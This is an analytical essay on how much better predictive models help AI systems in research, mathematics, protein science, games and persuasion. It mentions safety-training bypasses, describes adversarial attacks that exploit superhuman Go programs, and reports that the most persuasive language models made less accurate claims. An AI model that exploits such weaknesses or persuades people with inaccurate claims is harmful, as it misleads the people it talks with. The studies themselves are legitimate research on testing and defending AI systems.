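When a laboratory runs twenty tests at once, a better model that raises the success rate to 20 per cent saves only about a week, but it can still save a lot of money. With the model, the laboratory can succeed in 3.0 weeks by testing five ideas at once, using about 7 experiments on average. Without it, the laboratory needs about 31 experiments to go almost as fast. Parallel testing doesn't help when each result determines what to test next, or when there is only one suitable machine.

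The model does not have to be very accurate to raise the success rate from 5 to 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 ideas, 50 would work. If the model selects 40 of these and 160 of the other 950, 20 per cent of the selected ideas work. The laboratory now needs 25 ideas per success instead of 20, because the model rejects some good ones, but the extra ideas are worthwhile if ideas cost much less than experiments.

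### Whether models can predict results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this kind of prediction on AI research itself. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas from conference papers and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. Each pair described two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a language model's safety training, and the system predicted which had done better on most of a set of benchmarks. It was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs.

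GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent without the training, and other leading models of the time did little better. The scoring was rather harsh because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25 per cent, so the untrained models may have had some ability that their scores did not reflect.

A paper's own method usually beats the older methods it is compared with, so a system could do well by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older method had performed better.

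The evidence that the system beats people is more limited. On 45 pairs about language models, the system was right 64.4 per cent of the time and the majority view among five experts was right 48.9 per cent of the time, a difference of seven pairs. Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results would have raised the human score to 60 per cent. On 35 unpublished ideas, which could not have been in its training data, the system scored 63.6 per cent.

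If 5 per cent of ideas work, even 77 per cent accuracy on pairs saves only about a third of the experiments needed for one success. When the laboratory tests the idea the system ranks higher in each random pair, the success rate rises only to 7.6 per cent, because in most pairs neither idea works. One success then takes about 13 tries instead of 20. A knockout contest among 16 ideas would raise the success rate to 24 per cent if the system's mistakes were independent from round to round. They probably would not be, since a system that overrates an idea once is likely to overrate it again.

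In May 2026, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reported that small models trained to compare research ideas by their likely success matched or beat much larger ones. It did not test how much the small models would help researchers choose what to work on.

Neuroscience had produced a similar result earlier. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test in which each question shows two versions of a journal abstract, one with altered results. Fifteen language models picked the real one 81.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 human experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they were evidently using the background and methods too. But recognising the right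 result out of two is much easier than predicting it without being given any options.

In a harder test, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) described 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology and asked for their outcomes. Some questions offered three or four options, but more required a number or an explanation. The models scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts about 20 per cent. Guessing the multiple-choice answers and leaving the rest blank would have given an overall score of 10 to 13 per cent, so nobody did well. The best models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now several generations old and had no web search.

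The larger difference was that experts could tell better than the models which of their predictions to trust. Both rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on the outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80 per cent of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time whatever rating they gave.

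This affects how many experiments predictions can make unnecessary. An expert who picks out ten predictable experiments might skip them all and be wrong about two, whereas a model that is right a fifth of the time on every group of experiments gives no reason to skip any. However, the models were more accurate on questions that the experts had rated predictable, so a person could help decide when to rely on a model. The models' apparent inability to judge their own accuracy may be partly due to how Sehwag and colleagues measured it. They asked the models to rate their own confidence, whereas Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from how probable each text was under the model, and found that more confident answers were more often right.

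### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check a proof without a two-week experiment by writing it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and having a computer check every step. As in chess, the rules are completely known, and the hard part is finding a good sequence of moves.

Lean makes proofs easy to check, but writing a proof in it can take a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that settled a famous problem about distances between points. The proof was 18 pages in ordinary language but took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on an advanced result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

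FrontierMath Erdős tests AI systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he thought most interesting and difficult. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt of up to 72 hours and $300 of computing. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

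Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different versions of the harness. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that Astra solved five problems across all attempts:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
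| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that there is no such fraction.

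The trained network stayed the same, so the three extra solutions came from giving it more attempts and more resources. Chance clearly played a part. If Astra's true success rate on each of problems 548 and 571 is one in three, a single attempt at each would solve both only one time in nine.

Larger budgets mattered too, since all three extra problems cost more than $300 to solve. Astra had disproved problem 1 in the main test, but Epoch had calculated its spending using another model's lower prices. The attempt had actually cost $405, so Epoch did not count it.

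These gains were expensive. The main test cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra also failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems, so repetition helped only with a few problems it was already capable of solving.

A newer, unreleased OpenAI model did much more, producing 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of Epoch's 68 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits many of these solutions to OpenAI's release.

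A defender of the claim about model quality can cite this as evidence, because a better network apparently did with one prompt what Astra could not do in several attempts. But outsiders cannot yet check how much work went into each solution. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not publish the computing time for individual problems. It also quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who thinks claims about single prompts should be treated as unverified until others can use the model. A single prompt can also start a long search, since the model can try and reject many approaches before it answers. The rules of logic are the same for both networks, so the newer one's lead is a lead in model quality only if the term is read broadly to include knowledge of which steps are promising.

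Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, gives some evidence about how much the search itself matters. Several agents look for Lean proofs in parallel, and in the most elaborate version an algorithm coordinates them. The system solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, according to a Russian news report, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom point out that some of the nine were variants or parts of problems, and that only four problems were unambiguously resolved. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, later solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. The elaborate search was therefore not necessary to solve these problems. The comparison can't show whether it would solve problems that the simple agent never could, because it covered only problems that the elaborate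 search had already solved.

### AlphaEvolve

An automatic checker can also make a language model useful when most of the model's ideas are bad. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses this approach to improve computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, and other software runs and scores each new version. The system keeps the promising versions and uses them as starting points for further proposals. This repeated cycle of variation and selection is called *evolutionary* search. Google DeepMind has reported improvements on both mathematical and computing tasks.

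Suppose that one proposal in a hundred makes a program 5 per cent faster, and that the language model's output does not indicate which one. If the checker takes a minute per proposal, testing a thousand proposals takes less than 17 hours and yields about ten improvements. If their gains compound, the program ends up 63 per cent faster. If each test were a two-week experiment, the same thousand proposals would take over 38 years, run one after another.

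The language model predicts equally badly in both cases. A system with a fast checker can therefore work with much less accurate predictions, and accuracy becomes more valuable as tests become slower or more expensive. The checker also has to measure the right thing. A checker that measured only speed would give a high score to a program that runs fast on the test data but gives wrong answers elsewhere.

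### Research without an automatic check

Most research has no such score, because someone has to decide what would answer the question and whether the evidence is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on such research, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for.

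Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the language model, and additional money for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference without seeing the original. A researcher from each original team then reviewed the result. One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers, but they rejected these after weak tests on small or artificial datasets and settled for less interesting ones. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five hours. The other abandoned all six of its approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind would work. Both finished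 with more than half of their language-model budgets unspent.

The agents also received accurate warnings but did not use them well. Each could ask a separate AI reviewer to judge its draft. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. This resembles the gap between knowing and doing in the Gemma experiments, where a model calculated the best option and then picked another.

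A defender of model quality can reply that the agents had a poor idea of what makes research good. The AI reviewer was too lenient, usually calling the papers "weak rejects" when the experts thought they were much worse. It also listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones. It might have rejected any paper, good or bad, so its verdicts are limited evidence that it could judge research. Still, the agents had enough information to know that their approach was failing, and enough time and money to try another.

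Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw similar failures. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. The study covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. The core team acknowledges that some members are known for thinking runaway AI progress is unlikely, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results. Newer systems such as Astra might do better.

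Knowledge can also fail to improve practical laboratory work. In a randomised trial, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly raise novices' success at laboratory tasks.

### From protein shapes to medicines

AlphaFold 2 is probably the best case for studying what happens when a whole scientific field suddenly gains access to a very accurate model. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. According to Kellogg Insight, AlphaFold 2 was the first AI system to do as well as laboratory experiments in a regular competition for predicting protein shapes. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins in a free database, which later grew to about 200 million.

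Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that researchers determined protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold as before, which suggests that predictions did not simply replace experiments. They also found little sign that researchers moved towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly.

Instead, they used the predictions to help with their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, a common method, researchers record how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays and work out the protein's shape from the pattern, which is easier if they start with an approximate shape. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the share of experiments using such a starting shape rose by 21 percentage points among proteins with no similar known structure. By the end of 2024, more than half of the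 experiments on these proteins used a starting shape from AlphaFold.

Hill and Stein then looked at research that uses protein structures. Before AlphaFold, only about 8 per cent of the proteins in a large, carefully checked database had a known structure. Once predictions became available, research on the rest grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had a structure, as one would expect if the lack of a structure had been holding it back.

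The effect had not reached drug development by 2024. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in early testing of whether small molecules attach to proteins that had previously lacked a structure. They attribute this to companies first needing evidence that a protein matters in a disease. AlphaFold supplies the protein's shape but not this evidence, which takes further research. Finished medicines would take even longer to appear, so their absence by 2024 is weak evidence about AlphaFold's eventual value.

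Innovation Growth Lab (2025) reached more favourable conclusions about experiments and patents after analysing 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that researchers in this analysis who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Research linked to AlphaFold was also twice as likely as typical structural biology work to be cited in clinical articles, and significantly more likely to be cited in patents.

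These findings can be true even though the overall number of experiments hardly changed. The most productive laboratories may have been the quickest to adopt AlphaFold, so its users might have produced more than others anyway. Hill and Stein's comparison is less open to this problem because it compares types of protein instead of users and non-users. A patent citation is also weak evidence of a new medicine, because companies patent many things that never work. Innovation Growth Lab received funding from Google DeepMind, though it says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

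AlphaFold, an accurate model, has therefore had large effects on the next stage of research, but none are yet visible in the early drug experiments that Hill and Stein measured. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide discovery into several stages and argue that AI helps some much more than others, which would make this pattern unsurprising. They give AlphaFold as an example of a strong aid to design.

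### How better models could shorten the later stages

The laboratory example treats building and approval as a fixed 100 weeks, but some of that time could come from failures that a better model would prevent. Suppose each product takes 50 weeks to build and test, and half fail. If the laboratory always has another candidate ready, one success takes two products on average, which gives the same 100 weeks. A model that raised the success rate to 80 per cent would cut this to 62.5 weeks, and one that prevented every failure would cut it to 50.

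Perfect predictions at both stages shorten the whole process from 140 weeks to 52. Predicting late failures saves 50 weeks, and predicting early ones saves 38. Predicting late failures saves more, even though the early stage has ten times as many tries, because each late failure wastes far more time.

Better models could also shorten the final test itself by finding drugs with larger effects. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. If doctors recruit 10 patients a week, cutting a trial from 400 patients to 100 reduces recruitment from 40 weeks to 10. A model that predicted which patients would benefit could also reduce the number needed, because the trial could leave out people for whom the drug does nothing.

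This is a good argument against treating the later stages as fixed, and AlphaFold's record does not refute it. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein. Accurately predicting what a drug would do to a patient is much harder, and there is little evidence that any current model can do it. Rockefeller University describes research suggesting that AlphaFold's structures are accurate enough to help drug developers search through billions of compounds, but that search is still an early stage of drug development.

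Some of the remaining time would be hard for any model to remove. If a drug is supposed to prevent heart attacks over five years, the direct way to test it is to follow patients for five years. A trial could finish sooner if a model could predict heart attacks from something that changes earlier, such as cholesterol. But researchers would need good evidence that the prediction holds for this kind of drug, and the most convincing evidence would come from earlier trials that ran the full five years.

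## Opponents, allies and persuasion

People may change what they do when they learn what others know or expect, whereas a protein folds the same way whether or not anyone has predicted its shape. A better model of other people can therefore bring large gains, make no difference, or even leave everyone worse off.

### Playing safely without knowing the opponent

Some contests require no model of the opponent. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round. A player who chooses at random, with equal probability for each option, breaks even on average against anybody. If both players do this, neither can gain by switching to another strategy, which makes the pair of strategies an *equilibrium*.

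*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the same safety is also possible in much harder games. In an evenly balanced two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player with an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Given enough computing power and memory, a program can find such a strategy by playing against itself, so it needs the rules but no records of human play.

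Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals in 2017 at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game of hidden cards and bluffing. Its strategy came from self-play and was meant to be close to an equilibrium. It used the professionals' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, without trying to exploit their habits.

A safe strategy passes up easy gains, however. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then earns 25 cents a round on average, while the random strategy still earns nothing. A player needs a model of this particular opponent to collect the 25 cents. She also takes a risk, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win $1 every round. A devious opponent might have played rock early on to lure her into playing paper. She could compromise by playing paper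 in one round out of five and at random in the rest, which would earn an average of 5 cents a round against the original opponent and lose an average of at most 20 cents a round if the opponent switched.

A model of an opponent's habits is therefore valuable only while it stays accurate after the player starts to act on it.

### Weaknesses that an opponent can find

In large games, programs only approximate an equilibrium, so the guarantee no longer holds. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. Against top human players, it averaged a score of 78 per cent over 26 games, after an adjustment for luck. The researchers then trained another program solely to beat DORA, and it won about 90 per cent of its games against DORA.

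KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a similar problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attacking programs that won more than 97 per cent of their games against it, although KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. The attackers won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

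Later defences stopped the known attacks but not new ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three of them:

- KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but further training raised that attacker's win rate from zero to 92 per cent. This took 8 per cent as much computing as the defence.
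- Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the attackers from earlier rounds, yet a newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games against it.
- They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it too lost to attacks of the same general kind.

Extra search made the attacks less successful but did not stop them. One attacker won 56 per cent of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that ran 65,536 simulations per move, about a thousand times as many as it needs for superhuman play. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the weakness also affects several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

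Average results can hide such a weakness. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game in 1,000. Even if it loses all of those games, its win rate falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. But an opponent who can bring about that kind of position in nine games out of ten will win those nine, even though the program's average error in ordinary games is unchanged.

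KataGo has a far better general model of Go than the attackers that beat it. The attackers' advantage is a very accurate model of KataGo, because they can check how its network would respond in any position. A defender of the claim that model quality alone explains the advantage of capable systems can fairly count this as a success for accurate prediction, although the accuracy that helped the attackers was about a single opponent.

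### Knowledge that spoils a bargain

A person deciding alone cannot do worse on average by getting free information, provided she uses it sensibly, because she can always ignore it. But information can do harm when several people are involved, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971.

Suppose two farmers each expect a harvest worth 100, but a storm will destroy one harvest, with either equally likely to be hit. A harvest worth x gives a farmer a utility of √x, so the first 25 benefits him as much as the next 75. Without an agreement, each farmer has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5. If they agree in advance to split the surviving harvest equally, each is certain to get 50, which gives a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

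Now suppose a perfect forecast publicly reveals which farm the storm will hit before the farmers have agreed to share. The farmer whose farm is spared refuses to share, because he prefers 10 to 7.07, and the other gets nothing. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, each farmer's utility falls back from 7.07 to 5, even though both can now predict perfectly which farm will be hit.

The forecast harms the farmers here only because they can't use it to protect their crops. If it gave the threatened farmer time to save crops worth 60, the average utility would be (√100 + √60)/2, or 8.87, which is better than sharing without a forecast. Saving crops worth about 17 would be enough to match sharing.

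If instead one farmer secretly sees the forecast, he can agree to share only when his own farm is threatened. His average utility rises to (10 + 7.07)/2 = 8.54, and the other farmer's falls to 3.54. But once the other farmer knows that his neighbour has seen the forecast, he will refuse any offer to share, because he can infer from the offer that his own farm is safe. Both averages then return to 5. Others could likewise have reason to turn down bets and insurance deals offered by an AI system known for superior forecasts.

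### Giving up an option

The farmers can avoid this loss by signing a binding contract before the forecast arrives. The lucky farmer will later wish he could withdraw, but the contract is valuable to both because neither can. The economist Thomas Schelling made such *commitments* central to his analysis of conflict and bargaining.

Suppose two drivers meet in the middle of a one-lane bridge. A driver who backs up loses 2 minutes and the other loses nothing, but if neither backs up, they both lose 20 minutes. If one car visibly has no reverse gear, the other driver will back up, since losing 2 minutes is better than losing 20. The driver with the worse car gets through first, although both drivers have the same accurate model of the situation. Losing reverse gear could never help a driver who was alone on the bridge.

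Her advantage depends on what the other driver believes. If he doesn't know that her gear is broken, he may wait for her to move, and they both lose 20 minutes. They also lose that time if both cars have the fault. Schelling also pointed out that a threat cannot influence someone who never receives it, so being out of reach can be an advantage in bargaining.

Commitment, the ability to make promises or threats that others believe, can give one party an advantage over another with an identical model. A better model alone would not provide this advantage.

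### Learning how people play

Full Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for 34 *supply centres* on a map of Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of them. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and an attack usually needs support from a neighbour. Players therefore have to cooperate, even though only one can win outright. In the *no-press* version, they can communicate only through their moves.

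Self-play does not guarantee good results in a game like this, because there can be many incompatible equilibria. For example, two allies might agree that one attacks and the other supports, or the reverse. Either arrangement works, but a support order has to match the attack exactly, so a player who expects the wrong arrangement fails. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest case, because a program that invented its own language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

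The 2021 experiments had already suggested that this happens in no-press Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a seven-player version of DORA without human data and compared it with two programs that had learned partly from human games. The table shows the average score of one copy of each program in games against six copies of another. If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3 per cent.

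| One copy of | Against six SearchBot | Against six DORA | Against six HumanDNVI-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot (learned from human games) | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA (self-play only) | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU (human games, then self-play) | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA did slightly worse than average among six copies of SearchBot, yet SearchBot hardly scored at all among six copies of DORA. No single ranking describes these results, because success depends on what the other players expect. Even two versions of DORA trained separately by the same method each scored only 3 to 8 per cent against six copies of the other.

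For their next program, Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate human moves. Diplodocus then looks for good moves but pays a penalty for departing from what a person would do. Write h for the probability that a person chooses a move, v for the move's estimated value, and λ for the size of the penalty. If the calculation runs for long enough against fixed opponents, each move gets a probability proportional to

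h × e^(v/λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, and B is worth 0.1 more. A player with a penalty of λ = 0.1 chooses B 23 per cent of the time, while a player with λ = 0.0001 practically always chooses it. Diplodocus models other players as having a range of penalties, so it predicts fairly human behaviour from them. Its own penalty is very small after the opening turn, so it can choose the strongest reply to that behaviour.

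Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in 200 games, each with one program and six anonymous human players. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. DORA came 32nd with 13 per cent. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is unlikely to be due to chance.

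This is good evidence that model quality matters, since the main addition was a model of human behaviour. How the program used that model probably mattered too. Another program, BRBot, learned the best response to a plain imitation of human play. It came sixth with 23 per cent, too close to Diplodocus to show which was better. In a larger set of games among programs, however, BRBot scored 18 per cent and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot relied on mistakes that the imitation makes more often than real people do. They also note that programs trained only to imitate people tend to play worse than those people, so a model of human play is not enough without planning.

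### How Cicero won

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays Diplomacy and talks with other players in English. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played several games. That result could have come from good moves, persuasive messages or both.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate these causes. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The people entered their planned moves before each round of conversation, and the researchers could also see Cicero's plans. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the player who received it had not planned the move but then made it.

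Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it also held 99 of the 168 seats. If all the players had been equally skilled, it would have been expected to win about 14 games, so it won about six more than expected.

Cicero's messages were less effective than its moves. Cicero and the human players made suggestions at about the same rate per message, but people followed 10.9 per cent of Cicero's suggestions, compared with 21.1 per cent of those from other people. Human players suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4 per cent of its messages, twice the rate for messages from people, although the researchers found that it broke its commitments less often than people did.

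Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, where some copies could send messages and others could not. The messages were in ordinary English in some games, contained only information about moves in others, and were taken at random from old games in others. The best kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

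Both tests suggest that Cicero won mainly through strategy. But messages between copies of the same program may be unusually unhelpful, because the copies plan in much the same way. The human players knew that they were facing an AI and could usually identify it by the end of a game, so they may have ignored its good suggestions. The rounds lasted only ten minutes, which could have put people at a disadvantage, and the software that detected persuasion made mistakes.

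Cicero's strategy relied on predictions of how people play, so its success still partly supports the model-quality account. However, it lacked a comparable ability to change other players' plans.

### Strategy tests for language models

Tests of language models increasingly use games in which other players respond. Kaggle Game Arena, a joint project of Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle, began in 2025 with an exhibition chess tournament, which OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom reports that the models received positions as text, had no tools, and got no help checking their moves. These conditions test whether a model can both keep track of the board and plan.

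The result of a short knockout tournament also depends heavily on luck. Google therefore said in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that the main ranking would come from repeated matches between every pair of models.

Game Arena added two games with hidden information, Werewolf and poker, in early 2026. In Werewolf, some players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. In poker, players bet without seeing each other's cards. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* describes Werewolf as a test of communication and detecting deception, and poker as a test of how models handle risk. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then led the rankings, though newer models have since replaced them.

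Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that the leading models in Werewolf could spot when a player's votes contradicted their public claims and use this to win over teammates. A Werewolf score therefore combines prediction with persuasion, because a player could identify a hostile player but fail to convince anyone else. To separate the two, researchers could ask each model for its probabilities before every vote and compare them with the result.

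Poker scores also combine skill at sound play with skill at exploiting opponents. According to Google's announcement (as copied on DEV Community), models must infer their opponents' hands and adapt to their playing styles. Adapting to styles is exploitation, which an equilibrium strategy does not require. In rock-paper-scissors at $1 a round, an equilibrium player breaks even on average against someone who always chooses rock, while an exploiter wins $1 every round. A ranking based on total winnings against weak opponents can therefore place a reckless player above a sound one.

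When Diplomacy players can exchange messages, they can make promises and then keep or break them. Researchers can compare each promise with the move that followed, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did. But if language models play all seven powers, the results may be weak evidence of how well the models would play among people, for the same reason that DORA's results were.

A negotiation test can separately measure how much value a deal creates and how the two sides divide it. Suppose early delivery is worth 30 to a buyer and costs the seller 10. If they discover this, they can share an extra 20. Discovering it depends on understanding what the other side wants, a skill that a test recording only the price doesn't measure. Getting most of the 20 depends more on patience, commitment and each side's alternatives.

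In crisis simulations, models play governments that can threaten, back down or attack. These simulations are especially suited to studying threats and commitments. But their designers decide what follows from each choice, and nobody can check those outcomes against what a real government would have done. The simulations give better evidence about a model's tendencies, such as how readily it escalates, than about its skill.

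### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is much more persuasive when it has more information about the listener, along with several other explanations for persuasiveness. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their view on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. The table shows how much different changes added to the effect.

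| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| Choosing replies by predicted change of belief (open-source models) | +2.3 |
| Further training on successful conversations (open-source models) | +0.3, not significant |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | +2.3 |
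| Information about the listener | +0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a conversation would change somebody's mind. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This simple form of planning with a model of people made a small open-source model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The result supports the view that accurate predictions bring an advantage, as long as the system uses them to choose what to write.

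The researchers gave models people's initial views and their reasons, and in some tests also their age, politics and other details, but none of these methods added more than one point. The extra information may have helped so little because a conversation already reveals a good deal about the listener.

The number of factual claims was a better guide to persuasiveness. Instructions that led to more claims generally changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. The next-best instruction changed opinions by 1.4 points more than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Some others, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction.

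More persuasive models often made less accurate claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. They also do not prove that the model's picture of the world was less accurate, because a model can make a false claim in an argument and still answer the same question correctly elsewhere.

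### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the most persuasive participants could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group changed opinions compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

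| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

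The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited its speed and the length of its messages. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under limits similar to the debaters' speed and length, the AI had the same effect as the coached group, give or take less than two points. The limits did not change the networks' knowledge of the issues or of people. Text conversation gave the networks an advantage because they could use much more of that knowledge in the time available.

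The number of claims fits as an explanation for most of the results, but not for those of the coached debaters. By the study's figures, they made only about five claims per conversation, yet they were just as persuasive as the AI under the limits, which reduced its claims from about 37 to 12. The debaters apparently got more from each claim, through better selection, better timing or something else that the count does not measure.

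These results suggest that persuasion is partly a separate capability. It relies on knowledge of the subject and of people, and any advantage from choosing better arguments would count as model quality on the broad reading. But the same knowledge produced very different results depending on the instructions, the choice among possible replies and the speed of writing. Cicero predicted people's moves well enough to win but had trouble changing their plans.

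Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. In this test the AI's instructions emphasised what a donation would achieve, a strategy that earlier research had found effective.

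Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

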